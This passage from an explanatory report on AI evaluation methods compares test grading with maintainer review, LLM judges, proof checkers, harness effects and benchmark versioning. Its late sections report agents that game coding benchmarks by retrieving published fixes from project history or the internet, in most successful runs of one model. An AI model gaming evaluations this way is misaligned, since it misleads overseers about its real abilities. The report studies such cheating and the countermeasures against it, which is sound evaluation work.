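To check the assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, METR had maintainers look at 31 failed patches for 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one task (3.7%), and correcting for this rate barely changed the results. But the sample is small, and METR did not choose it at random. One case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. At that rate, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 12 points. OpenAI's example of the misnamed function shows that tests in SWE-bench Verified do reject valid patches, even after people had screened its tasks.

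### Whether the gap is growing

The models' scores rose faster on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews. METR puts the difference at 9.6 percentage points a year, but calls this only weak evidence, because the estimate changes greatly with the choice of data:

| Data | Extra yearly gain on the tests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 9.6 points | 5.5 |
| All models, raw | 15.5 points | 4.6 |
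| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 4.1 points | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 points | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 points | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 points | 10.5 |

The main estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, and the gap narrowed on scikit-learn. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model that did not lead on this benchmark at its release, cuts the estimate by more than half. With only five models, one unusual result can substantially change the slope of the trend line. The standard errors do not account for this because they treat the choice of models as fixed.

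The gap could grow even if the patches that pass the tests were not getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 58% of those patches, which is roughly the adjusted average here. A model that passes the tests on 40% of tasks then has a gap of 17 percentage points, and one that passes on 70% has a gap of 29 points.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, so both numbers involve some extrapolation. METR considers the gap between the two horizons robust but draws no conclusion about the difference in their growth rates.

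### One attempt without feedback

The human patches had an advantage that the 68% does not account for. A developer normally submits a patch, gets feedback, and revises it before the project merges it. The maintainers were therefore comparing finished human work with an agent's first draft. Many of their complaints were about problems an agent could probably fix after one comment, such as a wordy function or a departure from the project's style.

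METR raises this objection itself. It suggests a fairer comparison, which would measure how long people and agents take to reach a version that the project accepts, including all the rounds of feedback. It concludes only that someone who reads a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified as "solves 60% of real problems" will probably overestimate how useful the agent is without further help. It does not claim that agents are incapable of passing a maintainer's review, that it compared people and AI under equal conditions, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, and it thinks that better prompts and scaffolds could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the March study dates from September 2025, so the study's figures are a better guide to the difference between the two graders than to what agents can do now.

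### "It works" and "we would merge it"

The tests wrongly passed a patch if it did not fix the bug or if it broke something else. When a maintainer rejected a working patch for clumsy code, the tests were right that it worked, and the maintainer was judging more than that. Both kinds of rejection occurred in the March study, in proportions that varied by model. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 produced a patch whose only flaw was its code quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. By the maintainers' standards, GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models, a difference that could not be seen from the test scores alone.

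Whether code works can be a matter of interpretation. In one of the 18 earlier tasks, the agent had to write a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The agent's function returned the list, while the human's returned nothing. The task description did not specify what the function should return, and no test checked it. METR decided that the agent's core functionality was correct.

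The test result is probably the more relevant measure for a script that someone will run once and delete, while the maintainer's decision is more relevant for a change to a library that thousands of programs depend on. Maintainers may judge code differently once agents write and review much of it. METR considers the possibility that documentation and tidy formatting will matter less to agents than to people, but thinks this somewhat unlikely because these practices become more useful as a project grows.

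### Research tasks that no program can grade

A program can at least test whether code runs. Much of AI research, such as choosing a promising question or designing a good experiment, can't be checked this way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to some work of this kind. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks with checkable answers, but progress was harder to measure on tasks that depend on judgement, and the models were weaker at them.

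In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Even so, METR's rating of models on this kind of task had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" by November 2026 for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

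This method resembles a maintainer's review because the people who grade the work are the people who would use it. It also has the same weakness, since readers need to know how often the researchers would adopt a colleague's design to interpret "none useful". That rate can be well below 100%, as the maintainers' 68% shows.

Another task had models score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. This matters because any automated grader for documentation, code quality or research ideas will probably be an LLM judge. METR had already asked in 2025 how well such judges could replace checkable answers. Developers can train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, so abilities that no program can grade may lag behind for that reason alone. The lag might shrink if LLM judges became reliable enough to train on.

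These results rest on weaker evidence than those for code. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human completion times in the new set of tasks are estimates, and that the set has only a few judgement tasks. He quotes METR's Matt Putz, who calls such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

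Data from AI companies point in the same direction. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. Faisal also describes how the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate time horizons on real work. At a success rate of 80%, his estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. The grading method can explain only part of this gap, because the tasks also differ. An employee's request may be vague or depend on things that only colleagues know. In the March study, where tests and maintainers graded the same patches, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon differed by a factor of six or seven between the two methods.

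## Written answers and proofs graded by experts, LLM judges and proof checkers

An LLM judge can grade short factual answers about as reliably as a person. It agrees with people much less on worked mathematics, research reports and questions of quality, where people often agree less with each other too. Formal proofs are the exception, because a program can check every step.

### Short factual answers

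Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, took 400 answers to questions about facts, mathematics and short texts. GPT-4o had written half of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash the other half. Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as the judge and compared each answer with a reference answer. Two people then did the same without seeing its grades:

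| Graders | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| Judge and first person | 98.8% | 0.97 |
| Judge and second person | 96.2% | 0.93 |

These percentages correspond to 10, 5 and 15 disagreements. When three graders mark an answer right or wrong, any disagreement leaves one of them alone against the other two. The counts therefore mean that the judge was alone on 5 answers, the second person on 10 and the first person on none, so the judge departed from the majority less often than the second person did. The sample contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so chance would have produced about 50% agreement.

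Kappa was 0.95 for both models' answers, so there was no sign that the judge favoured its own answers. Short answers leave little room for favouritism, though, because style hardly matters when the grader only has to check whether a name or number matches the reference. All three graders also used the same answer key, which may contain mistakes.

### Right answers without proofs

A reference answer is less useful when the reasoning matters. Suppose an exam asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x for positive x. A student tries x = 1, 2 and 3, gets 2, 2.5 and 3.33, and answers 2. This is correct, but the student has not ruled out a smaller value at another x. A proof has to cover every positive x, for example by rewriting x + 1/x − 2 as (x − 1)²/x, which is never negative. A program that compares final answers would mark both solutions correct. Many research problems have no final answer, because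 the task is to prove a given statement.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, tested whether LLM judges can grade the reasoning itself. They collected 224 solutions by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 exam problems, and had a range of models write another 224 solutions to the same problems in the manner of a student. Experts scored both sets step by step. Four LLM judges then scored them with the help of a reference solution and the experts' rubric:

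| Judge | Same score as expert: student work | Same score as expert: model work | Off by 2+ points: student work | Off by 2+ points: model work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person regraded 50 of the student solutions. The two sets of scores matched on 82% of the solutions and never differed by two points or more, so the rubric was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

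Mao and colleagues looked for the causes of 64 large errors that Gemini 3 Pro made as a judge of student work. In 26 cases, the problem was mainly how much to deduct for a mistake. After a calculation error, the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that was not there, while the experts followed the rubric strictly. In 20 cases, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. For the exam problem above, a student might show that the slope of x + 1/x is zero at x = 1 without showing that this point is a minimum. The solution would look complete because every line would be true and the answer would be right. In the other 18 cases, the judge had trouble following work with skipped steps or an unusual layout.

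All four judges did better on the model-written solutions, which are closer to what an AI benchmark contains. Mao and colleagues suggest that models make more predictable mistakes than students. When they converted the errors into numerical representations of meaning, the models' errors clustered more tightly than the students'. A small language model was also worse at predicting the students' next steps. Rewriting the solutions in a different style did not close the gap in the judges' performance. Some of that gap could still come from transcribing the students' handwriting, a step the model-written solutions did not need.

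Even on model-written work, the best judge matched the experts' grades exactly only about two thirds of the time. The study used only 14 problems, all at high-school level, and the models were imitating students. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how well a judge would grade a research proof by one of today's strongest models.

Experts can grade research proofs, but slowly. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians released ten research problems as a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes one of its models' attempts and estimates that the model solved at least five. After experts commented on some of the proofs, OpenAI asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. This makes a proof easier to check, but it also changes what the experts are grading, because a vague step can hide a gap that the model fills only when asked. Soon after the challenge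 ended, Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that it was too early to say how many problems AI had solved without human help.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof without anyone having to read it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them for their significance and difficulty. To solve one, a model must submit a Lean proof or disproof that passes the checker, which the developers of Lean built to withstand attempts to cheat. Lean itself surely has some bugs, but Epoch AI expects them to cause false passes extremely rarely.

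A mistranslated statement is a more likely source of error, as in the earlier example of the odd squares. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the 68 statements. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18 and was still seeking expert review of them when it launched the benchmark in September 2026. Suppose a translation of "x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive x" left out the word "positive". The claim would be false, since x = −1 gives −2, and a model could earn full marks by disproving it without solving the original problem.

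Proof checkers can also cause many false fails if a test counts only formal proofs. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a deep result that the paper could cite but Lean's library lacked. On Epoch AI's benchmark, a model that finds a proof but cannot formalize it within the $300 and 72-hour limits gets no credit.

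In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. All the unsuccessful attempts ran out of budget. Epoch AI then let Astra make further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more problems. Each successful attempt at those three cost more than the original limit of $300. The 3% therefore measures what Astra could prove and formalize for $300 per problem. The share it could prove in ordinary language may be higher, but measuring that would take expert readers.

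Mathematicians faced that job on a much larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, OpenAI had formalized 300 main results in Lean, against a total of 719 manuscripts (about 42%). In *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, Chen (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

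One such error surfaced within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it may understate the errors because nobody can read hundreds of research papers in a day.

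If a wrong sign makes a step in a proof fail, Lean rejects the proof at that step. For a formalized result, a mathematician mainly needs to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, which is usually much quicker than checking the whole proof. If a result hasn't been formalized, someone still has to read the argument and any earlier manuscripts it builds on.

### Research reports and partial credit

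Evaluators can judge a research report by breaking the question of its quality into smaller ones, although no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks. One criterion might be that a report comparing two products ends with a clear recommendation. Each criterion is weighted by importance, and some weights are negative, so a report can lose points for errors.

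AI research tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity wrote one report per task, 303 in total. Nine human experts and three LLM judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) decided whether each report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

Sharma and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with the experts using a macro F1 score. For each possible verdict, F1 combines the proportion of the judge's verdicts of that kind that the experts also gave with the proportion of the experts' verdicts of that kind that the judge also gave. The macro score averages F1 over all possible verdicts, and 1 means perfect agreement. With three verdicts, the judges scored between 0.53 and 0.57. When the researchers counted "partly satisfied" as a fail, the scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more informative.

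Some of this rise comes simply from having fewer verdicts. If the judge chose "partly satisfied" and the expert chose "not satisfied", merging the two verdicts turns a disagreement into an agreement. Random guessing would also score about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts, but only about 0.33 with three. Rescaling the averages so that guessing counts as zero, as kappa does, lowers pass/fail from 0.73 to about 0.46 and partial credit from 0.55 to about 0.32. Agreement is still lower with partial credit, but by a smaller margin.

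The choice had a clear effect on the systems' scores and none on their order:

| System | With partial credit | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The wording of the criteria mattered about as much as partial credit. Adding short examples to the criteria improved pass/fail agreement by one to three points. When a language model rewrote the criteria in more detail, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The longer wording probably changed the meaning or emphasis of the human-written criteria.

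### Pass/fail or a scale from 0 to 5

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, seem to contradict this result, because they found the best agreement between people and models on a scale from 0 to 5. However, they compared that scale only with longer ones and did not test pass/fail grades. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on each scale, and could use fractions such as 3.5. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when both sides give identical scores and drops when graders differ a lot compared with the differences between items:

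| Scale | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 |

The differences between tasks were much larger. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement was 0.91 for judging how similar two sentences are, 0.58 for the quality of summaries and 0.52 for open-ended chat answers. The best scale was 0 to 100 for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 for chat answers. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

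The two studies also compared different things. Li and colleagues compared the average score of twelve people with the average of six models, so many individual errors cancelled out. Sharma and colleagues compared individual verdicts, so every error counted. The students mostly gave one score for overall quality, while the experts on ResearchRubrics judged one narrow criterion at a time. A report with 26 criteria gets a finely graded total even if each verdict is only pass or fail.

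Pass/fail grades therefore seem to suit specific criteria, and a short scale seems to suit an answer that someone has to judge as a whole. Agreement between graders should not be the only basis for the choice, because using fewer categories makes agreement easier but also discards information. Two graders who pass every answer agree perfectly, but their grades can't be used to tell good answers from bad ones.

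### What an average of human grades hides

When raters disagree about an answer, evaluators often treat the average or median as the correct grade. Suppose six raters score two answers from 0 to 4. All six give the first answer a 2, while three give the second a 0 and three give it a 4. Both answers have a median of 2, so a judge that gives both a 2 is scored as agreeing perfectly with the raters, even though none of them gave the second answer a 2.

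He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found that such disputes are common in software work, where maintainers had also differed over which human patches to accept. They reanalysed human ratings of 1,163 summaries of code, 400 commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program) and 124 pieces of code rated for readability. Some of the raters were volunteers or students, so part of the disagreement may reflect inexperience. For the commit messages, six people rated how well each message explained what had changed and why:

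| Question | All six gave the same score | Scores one point apart | Scores two or more points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Why it changed | 21.2% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and ordered scores. On the messages with the most disputed "why" scores, alpha was only 0.40 among the raters but 0.63 between GPT-4 and the raters' median, so GPT-4 appeared to judge these messages better than people did.

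This comparison is unfair to the people because the median of six scores is steadier than one person's score, and so easier to agree with. He and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median of the other five, and human agreement rose to 0.57. The remaining difference from GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

The way researchers select disputed items can also make a judge look better than it is. An item counts as disputed when the raters gave it different scores, sometimes only because one of them made a mistake. A judge whose scores weren't used to select the items will look better than the raters, even if it makes mistakes just as often overall. To demonstrate this, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place. On disputed code summaries, this person appeared to beat the other raters by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had.

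In the fairer comparison, people did better than the best earlier judge on all nine measures over all items. The gap was smallest for the "why" of commit messages (0.78 against 0.75) and largest for the fluency of Java summaries (0.52 against 0.22). The lead on readability could be due to chance.

Newer models did not consistently do better. On the "why" question, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. The comparison may favour the older judges somewhat, because earlier researchers had picked each as the best of several on the same data, and the newer models had to use the same prompts. Still, general ability alone evidently does not predict how closely a model will match human opinions.

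### Experts, non-experts and the cost of grading

An evaluator who cannot afford experts can hire non-experts or use an LLM judge. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared both options with existing expert grades. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays each after brief training, and three research assistants with little background in biology graded 48 answers to specialised biology questions. GPT-4.1 graded the same work using the experts' rubrics.

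On the essays, the non-experts' grades differed from the expert grade by an average of 16% of the scale, and GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points smaller. On biology, the non-experts' error was 14% and GPT-4.1's was 1.5 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures allow for differences between individual graders. Dev and colleagues calculated that their study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3.5 points on the essays and 8 points on biology, so both results are tentative. The results also cannot show whether GPT-4.1 grades as well as an expert, because that would require comparing individual experts with each other in the same way.

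The simplest method, giving the judge the experts' rubric in a single prompt, usually worked best. On HarmBench, a set of replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error with this method was 10% of the scale. The error rose to 24% when a model first split the rubric into smaller criteria, and to 44% when a model rewrote the rubric. These results, and the damage that rewriting did on ResearchRubrics, are a good reason to test any machine-written rubric against expert grades before using it.

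Grading one rubric item at a time sometimes helped weaker models. On biology, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%, although it made GPT-4.1 slightly worse. The study used older models and left out reasoning models, so these error figures may not apply to current judges.

The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy:

| Work | One non-expert | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
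| 47 essays | $300, 5 hours | $0.19, 10 seconds |
| 48 biology answers | $240, 4 hours | $0.16, 16 seconds |

The assistants cost the equivalent of $60 an hour, including institutional overhead. Even at typical rates for online crowd workers, people would have cost at least 400 times as much as the model.

These figures exclude the cost of expert grading because the experts' grades already existed. Anyone who builds a new test has to pay for expert work before they can tell whether a cheaper grader is good enough. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, about 28 hours per task. At $60 an hour, that would cost roughly $168,000.

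Grading a sample of answers by hand to check an LLM judge costs far less than grading them all by hand. At the non-experts' rate of $5 per biology answer, a sample of 100 would cost $500. Biologists with doctorates would probably charge more, and using three per answer, as the original biology benchmark did, would triple the cost.

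## The same test run by hand and through a harness

Staff at Epoch AI typed 48 research-level mathematics problems into GPT-5 Pro's web application, and the model solved six. A harness later sent it the same 48 problems, and it again solved six. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports both runs. GPT-5 Pro had no API at first, so the staff entered the problems and graded the replies themselves. Once OpenAI opened an API, they repeated the test with their usual scaffold. Both scores came to 13%, but the two runs together solved eight problems, so only four overlapped:

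| | Harness run solved | Harness run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Web run solved | 4 | 2 |
| Web run failed | 2 | 40 |

The equal totals make a very large effect of the interface unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The result changed on four problems, so the standard error of the difference is √4/48, or about 4.2 percentage points. A true gap of up to about 8 points in either direction would be consistent with these results. Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.4 points between APIs and chat websites, which would be fewer than two problems here.

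The four changed results may be due to chance. If GPT-5 Pro had a 75% chance of solving each of eight problems and no chance of solving the other 40, two runs through the same interface would, on average, solve six problems each and differ on three. Epoch would have needed several runs by each route to tell chance from a real effect. The tools also differed. The web application could search the web, while Epoch's usual FrontierMath scaffold gives the model a Python tool and a way to submit answers. Such differences can help on some problems, hurt on others and cancel out in the total. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a new scaffold can likewise change which tasks an agent solves in a benchmark without raising its overall score.

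### What a person gains and loses at the keyboard

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a larger test run by hand. Google commissioned the test, and Epoch kept editorial control. Deep Think had no API, so four evaluators entered all 350 FrontierMath problems in the Gemini app over several days. They saved each full reply and took a screenshot to show that Deep Think was on, and a second evaluator checked the screenshots. The evaluators asked for answers as Python functions so that a program could grade them, after checking on public problems that this request did not lower performance.

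Nineteen replies broke the required format, and nine of them still contained the right answer:

| Fault | Replies | Right answer inside |
|---|---|---|
| No Python function | 10 | 4 |
| Two copies of the function, which did not paste as valid code | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong type of answer | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong function name | 1 | 1 |

Epoch counted all nine as correct because it had imposed the format only for its own convenience. Such leniency is fair only if every model gets it. It raised the score by 3 percentage points to 29% on the three easier tiers, and by 2 points to 10% on Tier 4. The Tier 4 gain came from a single problem and was the same size as GPT-5 Pro's lead over Deep Think.

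A human grader can also notice when a right answer comes from bad reasoning. Epoch separately gave Deep Think a competition problem about how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of ten runs, but its reasoning was completely incorrect each time. Grading only the final answers would have given it 40%.

The main drawback of running a test by hand is scale. One pass through 350 problems occupied four people for days. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Nobody could collect that many runs by hand. Hand runs also leave less detailed records, since a screenshot shows that a mode was on, while a harness can log the settings and every tool call.

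Running a test by hand also gives testers more chances to influence the result. Deep Think sometimes returned nothing, so the evaluators retried up to ten times and kept the first reply, right or wrong. A tester who also retried answers that looked wrong would inflate the score. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each problem, a second try after each wrong answer would raise its expected score from 30% to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51%. A harness can enforce a neutral retry rule in code. The script used in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reran attempts that crashed but never those that gave wrong answers.

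### When harnesses disagree

A harness makes a test repeatable, but different harnesses may give different results. In 2023, three implementations of MMLU gave the same models different scores. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch suspected that different settings caused the gap but could not tell which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature. Such large gaps seem unusual on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch compared developers' GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own, and most matched closely.

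Even the type of API can change a score. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, through MiniMax's own API than through the format that most companies support. Scores for open models also vary with the hosting company. In Epoch's tests, hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some hosts switch to another version of a model without notice and keep the same name.

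Scaffolds can cause larger differences. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Starace tried three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The largest gap was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels. It falls to 14 points if attempts spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures instead of left out. The scaffold that did worst there also had different tools from the other two, so how it organised the work may explain only part of the gap.

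The best scaffold for one model may not suit another. On Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues paired four scaffolds with four models and found that the ranking of the scaffolds changed with both the model and the benchmark. They also recorded how often a run ended normally with something to grade, which separates wrong solutions from runs that broke down. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models and found no scaffold that was best for all of them. The share of general tasks on which GLM-5.3 earned full credit varied by 13.5 percentage points depending on the scaffold. Giving every model the same scaffold therefore removes one source of variation but can still favour some models.

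By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for two commercial tools. On METR's tasks, Claude Code did no better with Claude Opus 4.5 than a very simple scaffold, and OpenAI's Codex did no better with GPT-5 than METR's own more elaborate one. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. The results include corrections that could only help the commercial tools, because METR looked for tasks on which they did unusually badly and restored correct answers that the grading program had rejected over spaces or line breaks. However, time horizons have wide margins of error, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The tools may also do better in interactive use, which is how people normally use them. In METR's runs, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although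 there was no user to reply.

The computing resources given to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource limits. With the strictest limits, 5.8% of attempts failed for technical reasons, compared with 0.5% with no limits, and the score was 6 percentage points lower. Tripling the allowance prevented most of these failures but hardly changed the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that allowed methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

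On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, raising the memory allowance fivefold added only 1.54 points. Anthropic also names time limits as a factor but did not measure their effect.

### Keeping scores comparable after a change

In January 2026, METR changed two parts of its time-horizon test at once. As METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* explains, it enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from its own platform, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect. To isolate the effect of the move, METR compared five models on the old tasks on both platforms:

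| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

In task-by-task comparisons, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, and the differences for the other three models had no consistent direction. On the new tasks, all three models that METR tested on both platforms had nearly the same time horizon on each. The platform was therefore probably not the main reason GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes in the new version.

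The new version also made progress look faster, cutting the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the change mostly to a slightly different mix of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels the two versions separately, which helps readers avoid mixing their scores.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records changes in a dated log with version numbers. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It called the result version 2.0.0, retested key models and dropped earlier results from its default graph. In later entries, Epoch describes smaller changes and notes whether it expects them to affect existing scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* also lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately. The log shows which SWE-bench scores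 are comparable, but not how much each part of the February upgrade contributed to the higher scores.

Epoch also discloses that it uses only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems. Leaving them out would change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, as it would for a model that solved all 484 and none of the 16. For GPT-5 Mini, it changed the score by only 0.1 points.

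### Published solutions found during a test

Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that someone has already fixed. An agent with internet access can find the fix in a later version of the software, and sometimes the fix is in the project history on the test computer. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the model to have seen the task in training. Whether looking things up is legitimate depends on the test. Epoch allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and a mathematician could also consult papers.

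Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test records at CAISI, the centre for AI standards and testing within NIST. They found that at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified succeeded by using later versions of the code, and at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, by using solutions from the internet. The models in these records were from 2025 or earlier.

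The share can be much higher with newer models. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes how the coding company Cursor had an LLM examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the published fix. Cursor then removed the project history and blocked internet access except for software packages:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
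|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points (0.63 × 87.1), but the score fell by only 14, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without the published fix. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, the restrictions moved Composer 2.5 from ninth to last among 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort, so open access can distort rankings as well as scores.

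Cursor promotes its own private benchmark and has an interest in finding faults with public ones, but its own model's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro. The effect would probably be smaller in some other setups, because Cursor's copies of the tests still contained later project history that SWE-bench has since removed. Agents also tried to find fixes more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

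Operators close these gaps by controlling what the agent can reach. Epoch AI blocks the network during SWE-bench runs and deletes all project history after the original bug report. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends fitting the restrictions to the task. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in security tests install software and visit approved sites, because security experts legitimately use such resources. It also rewrote its instructions, which had never told models not to look up solutions to Cybench puzzles and, on another test, had included a rule so broad that it prohibited acceptable research.

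### Reading transcripts

A transcript is the complete record of an attempt, including the model's replies, tool calls and intermediate results. An agent that repairs a bug and one that copies the repair can get the same passing grade, but their transcripts differ. Failing grades can also have different causes. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tools in a review of 6,390 transcripts. If a safety test counts a refusal as a failure, a model that declined a dangerous task gets the same grade as one that could not do it.

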